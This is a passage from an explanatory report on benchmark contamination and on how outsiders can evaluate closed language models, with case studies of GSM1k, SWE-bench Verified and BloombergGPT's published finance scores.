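Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a fraction c of the questions, and can work out a fraction a of the rest. Its score is:

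c + (1 − c)a

On a 500-question test, a model that has memorized 50 answers and can work out 60% of the other 450 will get 50 + 270 = 320 right, or 64%. Without memorizing any answers, it would have scored about 60%. The 50 memorized answers add only four points because the model would have got about 30 of them right anyway.

In general the gain is c(1 − a), where c is the share of the test the model has memorized and a is its ability, meaning its accuracy on questions it hasn't memorized. The same leak therefore helps a weak model more than a strong one. A model with an ability of 90% would gain one point from those 50 answers. A leak can also reverse a ranking. A model with an ability of 65% that has memorized a fifth of the test scores 72%, ahead of an uncontaminated model that scores 70%.

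The evaluator sees only the total score. A model that scores 64% could have memorized none of the test and answered 64% of it correctly, memorized a tenth and answered 60% of the rest correctly, or memorized a fifth and answered 55% of the rest correctly.

### What a leak does to a model

The formula assumes that a model always gets memorized questions right and that the leak doesn't affect the others. Recent experiments show that both assumptions can be wrong.

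Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) trained small models (up to 344 million weights) on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but with around 100 copies, they scored near the maximum. A test can therefore be in the training data with little effect on the score, although larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

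When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one randomly chosen token can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution. So c in the formula depends on the evaluator's settings as well as on the training data.

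Leaked test questions can also improve a model's answers to questions that did not leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models on reworded test questions. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. The models also did better on questions from the same benchmark that had no counterpart in the training data. They had apparently learned to answer that kind of question, which is more than memorizing answers but less than the general skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

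### Looking for leaks from outside

A developer can search its training data for long strings of words that also occur in a test. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model because they don't have the data, and none of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed the overlap between its training data and tests. Searching for matching strings also misses reworded questions. The developers of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, tried hard to filter out duplicates of test questions, but *Soft Contamination* reports that many reworded versions remained.

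Without the data, evaluators have to look for signs of contamination in what the model produces.

| Test | What the evaluator needs | Does a text-only API suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare old questions with new equivalents | New questions of matching difficulty | Yes |
| Compare questions from before and after the training cutoff | Dated questions and a reliable cutoff date | Yes |
| Ask the model to complete test items | The test and its name | Yes, unless a filter blocks the answer |
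| Check for a preference for the published order | The probability of text that the evaluator chooses | No |
| Plant marked items in the test | Control of the test before publication | Yes |

### New questions of the same kind

The best-known comparison with new questions is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote to match GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems from 2021.

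The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard. Shah and Chava found that ChatGPT trailed a fine-tuned model by more on unpublished data, but this is weak evidence of contamination because the tasks differed. Zhang and colleagues matched their new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. People shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

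Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, with the Phi and Mistral families showing the most consistent drops. Even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved over half of GSM1k. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

The leading models may still have been contaminated. A model that could solve 95% of the problems without memorization, and had memorized a fifth of GSM8k, would gain only one point, which is about the size of the sampling error with this many questions. Zhang and colleagues doubted that careful filtering explained the result, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. They thought it more likely that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones.

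A drop in score doesn't prove that the test leaked. Models that gave the GSM8k text a higher probability tended to drop more, but there were clear exceptions. A developer could also cause a drop by training on similar problems, or by choosing the version of a model that did best on GSM8k.

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 open-weight models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination among these models was mostly uniform, so it could raise every model's score without changing the order.

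They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test set scored 19 percentage points higher on the original questions than on reworded ones, after an adjustment for how much harder the rewording had made them. The adjustment matters because even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions in HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. The method missed models that had trained on the reworded versions. Detecting those would require a comparison with newly written questions.

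The result supports the broad order of a leaderboard more than the order of its top few places. A rank correlation over 47 models mostly reflects large differences in ability, such as those between models with two billion and 70 billion weights. A buyer is more likely to compare two models a few points apart, where a move of three places matters. Xiao and Cheng's models are also from 2024 or earlier, and none is closed.

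### Before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the most recent text in its training data. Questions written after the cutoff cannot have been in that data, so a sharp fall in accuracy on them suggests that the model had memorized earlier ones. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

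That result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both sets, the probability of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be less than one in 100,000. But the recent problems could have been harder, and ten of each is too few to match the sets carefully for difficulty. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date, and later rounds of training may include newer text.

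Comparing different models in this way is harder still. Xiao and Cheng tried to compare models that were too old to have seen a benchmark with models that could have seen it. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine of the benchmarks had no models that were old enough. A set of 69 models included a few, but they were old and weak, so the comparison could not separate the effect of contamination from general progress in models. On GSM8k, the estimated effect changed sign depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged the questions.

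### Completing a test item

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave a model a dataset's name and the beginning of one of its items, and asked it to finish the item exactly. In one example, the item began with a dog chasing a cat up a tree and one of them waiting at the top. GPT-4 produced the published second sentence, "The cat waited at the top," when it was given the dataset's name, but wrote a different one without the name.

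Golchin and Surdeanu tried ten items from each part of a dataset and flagged that part if the model reproduced one item exactly or two almost exactly. By this rule, GPT-4 had seen test data from the AG News, WNLI and XSum datasets. The method agreed with human experts in 92–100% of cases, but the experts were judging whether the completions matched and did not know what was in OpenAI's training data. Golchin and Surdeanu also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on some datasets themselves, and the method detected those leaks.

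An exact match of a long, unusual passage is strong evidence that the model trained on it. A partial match may be chance, especially if the item came from a web page the model could have seen elsewhere. Failure to complete the item is very weak evidence that the model didn't train on it, because training on a question can improve the model's answer even if the model can't recite the question, and some providers filter out output that closely matches the training data.

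### A preference for the published order

If the questions in a test are in random order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a statistical test on this idea:

1. Divide the published test into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions.
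2. Get the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each block many times, and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order. If the differences are above zero by more than chance would explain, the model has probably trained on the file.

Suppose the published order beats the shuffled average by a mean of 10 over 50 blocks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 20/√50, or 2.8, so the mean is 3.5 standard errors above zero. A clean model would produce a result like that less than once in 1,000 tests.

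Unlike the other comparisons, this one has a known false-alarm rate and doesn't depend on matching the difficulty of different questions. Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text, into which they had inserted test sets varying numbers of times. The method reliably detected sets that appeared ten or more times, began to work at around four copies and missed single copies. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in widely used open-weight models. The method can only detect a leak of the original file in its original order, so it would miss a test set whose questions the developer had shuffled.

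Step 2 is the main obstacle for closed models. The evaluator has to supply the text and get back its probability, not just the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that allows this.

A newer method, *DyePack* (2025), does not need the model's output probabilities. It adds marked items with randomly chosen answers to a test before publication. A model that has trained on the test will tend to give those answers when the marks appear again. If there are eight marks, each paired at random with one of ten answers, a model that has not trained on the test has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of matching six or more. Because the items must be added before publication, the method cannot help with the many benchmarks that are already public.

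Modern training makes contamination harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) that the performance of existing detection methods fell towards chance after reasoning models went through reinforcement learning, even though the models' scores were still inflated. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for detecting test questions that leak during reinforcement learning, which earlier methods did not cover.

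### Questions that evaluators send to the provider

Researchers can also leak a test by running it on a closed model, because they have to send the questions to the provider, which may keep them and train on them later.

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) measured how often researchers could have given OpenAI test data to train on during ChatGPT's first year. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but, from March 2023, not on requests through its API. Balloccu and colleagues found 255 papers. Of the 212 that were relevant and had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, 90 (42%) had used the website.

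Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including almost all the samples in 142 of them. Some researchers included the correct answers in their prompts. Others sent datasets they never published, so OpenAI may have been the only other organization with a copy.

These are counts of what OpenAI could have used, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it went into training. The total could be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. But the total also leaves out experiments that researchers never wrote up.

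Using the API reduces the risk that test problems end up in the training data, but only if the provider keeps its promise not to train on them. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies through their APIs. They believed that the companies would not train on it, but held back a few problems in case they were wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty questions can together ruin a benchmark. It has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark.

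In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the remaining failures.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, a program could pass one task only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

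The 59.4% applies to the audited tasks, which were unusually hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If those 82 tasks are close to impossible, a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%, and a higher score would be suspicious.

Some models did seem to use information that the tasks didn't give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full test. Its reasoning on one of them named the software version that had introduced a parameter the hidden tests required but the task did not explicitly ask for.

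OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini returned details of the problem and the correct change, including line numbers.

This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material. GPT-5 was given the answers and could have revealed them, but OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can use the formula to correct the scores.

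The two faults also make each other worse. If a task requires a function name that it doesn't mention, an able programmer will usually fail it, but a model that has memorized the original fix will pass. On such tasks a is close to zero, so nearly every memorized answer adds a full point to the count.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found some leaks there too, but they were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

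Models can also find the answers during the test, which can inflate a score even if the training data didn't contain them. In SWE-bench Verified, the official fixes are part of each project's later history, so Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access before running the benchmark.

### Private and renewed tests

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious remedy, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. They cannot look for faulty questions, as they could with SWE-bench Verified, or check whether the test measures what its name suggests. Truong and colleagues also warn about conflicts of interest, since an organization that ranks models may sell services to their makers.

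They recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure, how it is scored, and the evidence that it works. They base this on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

Keeping test questions secret seems a sensible compromise, but it is harder with AI models than with students, who forget most of an exam. A model's provider can record every question sent through its API, so a private test of a closed model stops being private once someone uses it, unless the provider agrees not to keep the questions.

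Some benchmarks limit the effect of such leaks by replacing their questions regularly, and others by generating new ones from templates. When questions are replaced, a lower score on this year's edition may just mean that the new questions are harder. Templates keep the difficulty steadier but produce variations on a few problems, which a model can learn to solve without getting better at anything else. Neither approach stops developers from training on similar tasks.

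A 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests that the measured gap between them depends considerably on whether the tests are public or private. It covered nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers took a series of scores, usually five points apart, and measured how long an open-weight model took to reach each score after the first closed model did. Open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

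One explanation is that developers of open-weight models filter out less test material, or train more directly for public benchmarks. If so, public scores make these models look several months more advanced than they are. But the public and private benchmarks also differ in other ways:

- Subject: all three of the benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning were private, and open-weight models may simply be weaker at reasoning.
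- Hosting: to keep private questions away from the developers, evaluators often run open-weight models through other companies, whose faults can lower the scores.
- Source of the scores: many results on the public benchmarks came from the developers themselves, particularly in earlier years.
- Access: some "private" questions had reached closed developers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and ARC Prize sends its semi-private puzzles through companies' APIs. This could have raised the closed models' scores.

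The comparison can't separate these explanations because no benchmark appears in both groups. An experiment like GSM1k could, by testing the same models on the same hosts with both published questions and secret equivalents of matching difficulty.

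## What can be concluded about a model that outsiders cannot run?

Some developers never let outsiders query their models, so evaluators have only the scores and descriptions that the developers publish. The best-known example is BloombergGPT, a language model for finance that the data company Bloomberg described in March 2023 but never released. Researchers have cited its scores for more than three years but cannot rerun the tests on the model.

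*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion weights. About half of its training data was general public text, and the rest was FinPile, a collection of financial documents that Bloomberg gathered. Some of FinPile is private, but 82% comes from web pages that Bloomberg selected. Bloomberg's own news and analysis made up only 0.7% of the training data.

Bloomberg kept the model private mainly to protect this data. Bloomberg sells access to its archive, and people can sometimes extract long passages of training text from a model's weights. Wu and colleagues also worried that people could use the model to imitate press releases and news. They acknowledged that outsiders cannot fully evaluate a model without access to it.

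"BloombergGPT: A Large Language Model for Finance" uses GPT-3's published scores on general tests because the researchers could not run the model themselves. They put these scores in a separate column and left them out of their count of which model won most often. They had no GPT-3 scores for finance, so on financial tasks they compared BloombergGPT only with the open-weight models GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. They did not include ChatGPT, which had been released four months before the paper.

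### What the published scores show

Wu and colleagues used five public tests of financial text:

- FiQA: judge the sentiment towards a company in headlines and short social media posts.
- Financial PhraseBank: judge whether a sentence from the news is good, bad or neutral for investors.
- Headlines: answer yes-or-no questions about news on the price of gold.
- Names: pick out people, places and organizations in financial agreements.
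- ConvFinQA: answer a series of questions about the numbers in a company's earnings report.

The scores for the first three are weighted F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is. The last column below shows the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer, calculated from the label counts in the paper.

| Test | BloombergGPT | Best of the other three | Most common answer |
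|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 75.1 | 53.1 | 45.0 |
| PhraseBank | 51.1 | 50.3 | 44.4 |
| Headlines | 82.2 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Names | 60.8 | 61.0 | – |
| ConvFinQA | 43.4 | 36.3 | – |

BloombergGPT came first on four of the five tests, but only its lead on FiQA was large. On PhraseBank it scored less than seven points above a program that labels every sentence neutral.

BloombergGPT's biggest leads were on Bloomberg's internal tests, where outsiders have neither the model nor the questions. On five sentiment tasks it averaged 62.5, against 35.8 for OPT, the next best. Readers can still check whether the reported results are consistent. The paper's text gives BloombergGPT a lead of at least 25 points on every sentiment task except social media, but the table shows a lead of 14.7 points on news about companies' environmental and social policies.

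The other models' scores are also strangely low. A program that picks one of three labels at random should get a weighted F1 of about 33% or more, however common each label is. On news about companies, the other three models scored between 14% and 21%. They probably kept choosing a label that was rarely right, which can happen when a model favours one answer word regardless of the text. BloombergGPT scored 79.6% on that task, so it evidently had some ability the others lacked. But because the others did worse than guessing, its 59-point lead over the best of them is little evidence of how it would compare with a model that could do the task.

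### Leaving the model out or copying its scores

Shah and Chava ran every model in *Zero is Not Hero Yet* themselves, and left out BloombergGPT because they had "no way of accessing it". Yang, Tang and Tam (2023) also left it out of *InvestLM*, where they tested their own finance model. They put 30 investment questions to their model, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and asked six financial experts to compare their model's answers with the others'. Nobody outside Bloomberg could have included BloombergGPT, because the test required new answers from each model.

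Outsiders can instead copy the published scores. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same five public datasets and compared the results with Bloomberg's figures. "Examples" in this table means the prompt included solved examples.

| Test | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, examples | GPT-4 | GPT-4, examples | BloombergGPT (copied) |
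|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 75.9 | 78.3 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 75.1 |
| PhraseBank | 78 | 79 | 83 | 86 | 51 |
| Headlines | 71.8 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 82.2 |
| Names | 29.2 | 51.5 | 36.1 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| ConvFinQA | 59.9 | – | 76.5 | – | 43.4 |

Li and colleagues concluded that both OpenAI models generally did better than BloombergGPT, except at finding names. But in their table, ChatGPT also trailed BloombergGPT on headlines by at least seven points.

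### Do the scores measure the same thing?

A copied score is comparable with a new one only if both come from the same test items, the same number of examples in the prompt, the same metric and the same way of reading the model's answer. The two studies differ on several of these:

| Test | Wu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 235 items, 5 examples | 223 items, 0 or 5 examples |
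| PhraseBank | 970 items, 5 examples | 970 items, 0 or 5 examples |
| Headlines | 2,283 headlines, nine questions each, 5 examples | 2,114 headlines, six questions each, 0 or 5 examples |
| Names | 98 sentences, 20 examples | 98 sentences, 0 or 20 examples |
| ConvFinQA | 1 example, correct earlier answers supplied | No examples, model's own earlier answers supplied |

Neither FiQA nor PhraseBank had an official test set, so each team held back a fifth of the data for testing. The two teams probably tested on different sentences.

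The mismatch on headlines matters more. Li and colleagues could get only a version of the dataset with six questions per headline, because its creators had filtered it after Bloomberg's test. By Wu's label counts, a program that always gave the most common answer to each question would score 75.8% on all nine questions but 70.7% on those six. The six-question version is therefore probably harder, which could explain most of ChatGPT's deficit and suggests that GPT-4's lead of about four points is an underestimate.

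ChatGPT scored 16 points higher than BloombergGPT on ConvFinQA, even though the differences in prompting favoured BloombergGPT. Wu and colleagues gave BloombergGPT a complete solved conversation first and added the correct answer to the prompt after each question. ChatGPT had no example, and its own earlier answers went into the prompt, so one mistake could cause errors in later answers.

How each team read the answers is harder to compare. For sentiment and headlines, Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted labels, without asking it to write anything. They tried three ways of adjusting those probabilities and reported the best result for each model and task. Picking the best of three after seeing the scores tends to raise them a little. ChatGPT wrote its answers as text, which software then had to interpret.

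Wu and colleagues accepted only exact matches for ConvFinQA. Under such a rule, "11.80" is wrong if the expected answer is "11.8". If Li and colleagues scored less strictly, formatting could account for some of the 16 points.

It is unclear how many questions BloombergGPT answered. Wu and colleagues report 1,490 conversations and 5,932 questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) list only 421 conversations in the part of *ConvFinQA* that both teams used, with an average of 3.67 questions per conversation across the whole dataset. Since 421 conversations should contain roughly 1,500 questions, Wu and colleagues probably counted each question as a conversation. Their 5,932 questions may therefore include repeats, and if they scored every repeat, long conversations would have extra weight.

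Copying scores can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues list FinQANet, a specialized model, at 61.2 on ConvFinQA and 68.9 on a related test called FinQA. But 68.9 is the ConvFinQA score in the paper that introduced ConvFinQA, so Li and colleagues appear to have swapped the columns. With the right figure, ChatGPT trails FinQANet on ConvFinQA by nine points instead of one.

### How much could be chance?

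Even if two tests match perfectly, the scores depend on which items happened to be in them. For a score p on n items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

ChatGPT's score of 75.9% on 223 FiQA items has a margin of error of ±5.6 points. BloombergGPT's score has a similar margin, and the margin for the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squares, or ±7.9 points. The scores differed by 0.8 points, which is no evidence that either model is better.

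The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Compared with BloombergGPT | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on FiQA, no examples | +0.8 | ±7.9 |
| GPT-4 on FiQA, no examples | +12.1 | ±7.1 |
| ChatGPT on PhraseBank, 5 examples | +28 | ±4 |
| GPT-4 on names, 20 examples | −4.1 | ±7.7 |
| ChatGPT on ConvFinQA, no examples | +16.5 | ±6.7 |

BloombergGPT's apparent advantage over GPT-4 in finding names could easily be due to chance, but the gaps on PhraseBank and ConvFinQA are far too large to be. The sample size for names is the 311 names in the test sentences. For ConvFinQA it is the 421 conversations, a cautious choice because the number of questions is larger.

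These margins are approximate because the formula is meant for a simple proportion of correct answers, and F1 is calculated differently. A better method is to resample the test items at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate F1 each time to see how much it varies. But this requires the model's answer to each item, and Bloomberg published only totals.

Individual answers would also allow a more sensitive comparison. Suppose two models take the same 223-item test and differ on 20 items, with one model right on 15 of them and the other right on 5, for a lead of 4.5 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Someone who saw only the two totals, at around 75%, would calculate a margin of error of about ±8 points on the lead and could not rule out chance.

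The copied scores are good evidence that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT at judging sentiment and answering numerical questions. PhraseBank is the most convincing case because the set-ups were similar and the gap was very large. However, ChatGPT may have seen the labelled sentences in training, since the dataset had been public for years.

The comparison also doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat BloombergGPT if both had the best possible prompts. Wu and colleagues deliberately used plain prompts without task descriptions. They had only planned to train BloombergGPT to follow instructions, while OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to do so.

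### What outsiders still cannot find out

Nobody outside Bloomberg can test BloombergGPT on a new task. Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three more datasets, including one of tweets about stocks, but had no BloombergGPT scores for comparison.

Researchers could also see how ChatGPT went wrong. It once found three correct amounts, $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million, but added them up to $3,672 million instead of $2,672 million. It also sometimes failed to work out what "that" referred to in a follow-up question. BloombergGPT got more than half of the ConvFinQA questions wrong, but outsiders can't tell whether it misread the tables, miscalculated or wrote the right number in the wrong format.

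Speed is a partial exception. Bloomberg published no response times that would let customers judge a service, but it did publish the model's full architecture, including its 70 layers, width of 7,680 and vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Outsiders can therefore build an untrained copy and measure an idealized runtime, which they cannot do for GPT-4. At two bytes per weight, Bloomberg's model takes up 101 gigabytes, so two A100s would need at least 25 milliseconds to read the weights for each token.

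The most important open question is whether Bloomberg's data made the model better at finance. Wu and colleagues credit their results first to the internal data, then to the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), and finally to an up-to-date architecture. But the models they compared also differed in size and training computation, and they even leave the effect of the tokenizer to future research.

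A direct test of FinPile's effect would be to train the same model twice, once with FinPile and once with an equal amount of other text. As far as anyone outside Bloomberg knows, only the first model exists. BloombergGPT predicted the text of new financial documents better than the other models, especially company filings, which suggests that FinPile taught it how such documents are written. This result is weaker evidence that BloombergGPT can answer questions about them.

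Training on text from the tests may also have helped. Wu and colleagues say that FinPile probably contained the texts from the internal tests, though without the labels. The other models may also have been trained on some of these texts from the web.

Bloomberg published a few of BloombergGPT's answers. It turned requests such as "Tesla price" into Bloomberg's query language after being shown three examples, and it correctly named the chief executives of five companies. Because Bloomberg chose which answers to print, they show that the model could do these things at least once, but not how often it failed.

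### How later papers treated the model

Some later papers are careful about what Bloomberg's results show. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes BloombergGPT as having "reported good performance" on several tasks. *FinGPT* (2023), which introduced an open alternative, accepts that BloombergGPT beat earlier models by a wide margin but argues that its closed data and weights hold back research.

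Other papers repeat Bloomberg's results as if they were settled. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reprints Bloomberg's tables, including the internal tests that nobody else can run. *FinLoRA* (2025) says that FinGPT surpassed BloombergGPT, but that comparison has to rely on Bloomberg's published scores. Repeating the results adds no independent evidence about the model.

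Later papers have also made larger claims for BloombergGPT. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) says it "proved that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks", which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' results for GPT-4, a general model. *AI Trading* (2026) credits BloombergGPT with state-of-the-art results in sentiment, headlines and name recognition. Wu and colleagues limited their claims to comparisons with other large language models, and GPT-NeoX narrowly beat BloombergGPT on name recognition. In Li and colleagues' tables, small models trained for one task did much better than BloombergGPT, scoring 95.4% on headlines and 82.7% on name recognition.

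*AI Trading* also says the training data included four decades of Bloomberg's documents. Bloomberg has been collecting documents for about that long, but those in FinPile date only from 2007 to 2022.

In A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap* (April 2026), Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, Wayne Barlow, calls BloombergGPT a research model that is "actually not used at all in any of our products". The Terminal is Bloomberg's subscription service for finance professionals. Its AI assistant, ASKB, uses commercial models, open-weight models and small models that Bloomberg builds. The Trade's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal* also reports that ASKB runs on commercial and open-weight models.

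This doesn't mean that BloombergGPT failed, since Bloomberg may have found that it could buy or download better models than its own 2023 one. But a bank can't use BloombergGPT's scores to judge the product it can buy today.

### Restricted models in 2026

ASKB is easier to evaluate than BloombergGPT, but only for people with access. Bloomberg made it generally available on the Terminal in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Dernière évolution d'ASKB* (2026). As of April, Bloomberg had internal accuracy targets but had published neither those nor the results. Subscribers can test ASKB on their own questions, but everyone else has less evidence than they had for BloombergGPT, which came with scores.

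An advertised score can be impossible to reproduce even when the model is on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got its higher cybersecurity score at a reasoning level customers could not buy. An outsider could still try to reproduce the lower score, which did not use that level, and would have more reason to trust the higher one if they succeeded. Outsiders cannot run BloombergGPT at all, so they cannot make even this partial check.

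Evaluators can also lose access to a model partway through their work. While Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline in June 2026, researchers who had saved the models' answers could still compare them with other models' answers item by item. Li and colleagues could not do this with Bloomberg's totals.

Outsiders can't always check a developer's pre-release score once the model is out, because the developer may release a different version. OpenAI did this with o3, so Epoch AI's lower FrontierMath score for the released version couldn't show whether OpenAI's original figure was right.

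## What would make results on closed models more reliable?

When scientists propose a new method, they usually compare it with a baseline, a system that readers already know. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, a post that nine other researchers helped with, Rogers (2023) argued that closed models should not be used as baselines in research on language technology. She proposed that reviewers should never demand a comparison with a model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible".

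Suppose a researcher changes a model's design and the new model beats GPT-4 by three points on a test. To credit the design for the gain, the researcher would need to know that GPT-4 does not already use something similar, that the gain does not come from a difference in size or training data, and that GPT-4 was not trained on the test. OpenAI had disclosed none of this. A claim to match GPT-4 more cheaply has the same problems, and readers would also need to know what GPT-4 cost to train.

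Rogers also warned that research on closed models can quickly lose its value. If someone publishes a list of a model's failures, the company can fix those cases without addressing the cause. Her example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which randomly added gender and identity terms to prompts to make its pictures look more diverse, while the underlying model probably kept its stereotypes.

She calls a model "open" only if anyone can download, run and share it, and the developer documents the training data for each version. An open-weight model with undocumented training data would not qualify.

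The main argument for including closed models is that they are often the most accurate and most widely used, so a study that leaves them out may be less relevant. A study of what chatbots tell patients, for example, would be of limited use without ChatGPT. Rogers partly agrees, since she considers independent analysis of commercial systems necessary and treats GPT-4's scores as proof that "some unspecified combination of current methods and data" can reach that level. But she advises researchers to claim an improvement over the best open model rather than claim the best result overall.

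ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for major conferences in the field, has a more flexible rule. It tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". If a paper claims to have the most accurate system for summarizing contracts, a reviewer can fairly ask for a comparison with ChatGPT. If it claims that a new training method reduces errors, the useful comparison is with the same model trained the old way. Rogers has helped to shape the organization's policies, and its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* credit her with a major update in October 2024.

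### Which claims can a closed model support?

Michaelov and colleagues also start from the claim a researcher wants to make. They describe three obstacles: a service can change or disappear (the versioning problem), outsiders can't separate the model from the rest of the service (the credit assignment problem), and a closed service usually returns only text, but many tests need probabilities or the model's internal state (the information restriction problem).

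One test sentence describes a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its top choice is a different word. A text-only service shows only the word the model picked, not these probabilities. The researcher could ask the model which of the two words makes more sense, but that tests its ability to answer questions about sentences. Earlier research suggests that this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, and closed models are often both.

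The following table applies the verdicts of Michaelov and colleagues to examples from medicine.

| Kind of claim | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A chatbot told someone with an emergency to book an appointment | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable solution | A model suggested a diagnosis that a blood test confirmed | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | A model judges urgency correctly in 85% of cases | Only with a stable version | Yes |
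| Comparison | Model A judges urgency better than model B | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the service | Yes |
| Explanation from behaviour | A model understates urgency because its training rewarded a reassuring tone | Only if the provider also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explanation from internal mechanism | A particular part of the network represents urgency | No | Sometimes |

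One saved conversation proves that a chatbot gave bad advice, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot does so. Examples that show a model can do something are easier to misread. Rogers mentions reports that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. Those games showed that the system could play, but this would be surprising only if the model had not trained on a lot of chess.

The verdict on evaluation seems slightly too strict, because evaluators can sometimes check whether a model changed during their study. The hourly monitoring of token probabilities described earlier, for example, found no sign of change in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But an 85% score applies only to the days of the test, and no provider guarantees that it will hold next month.

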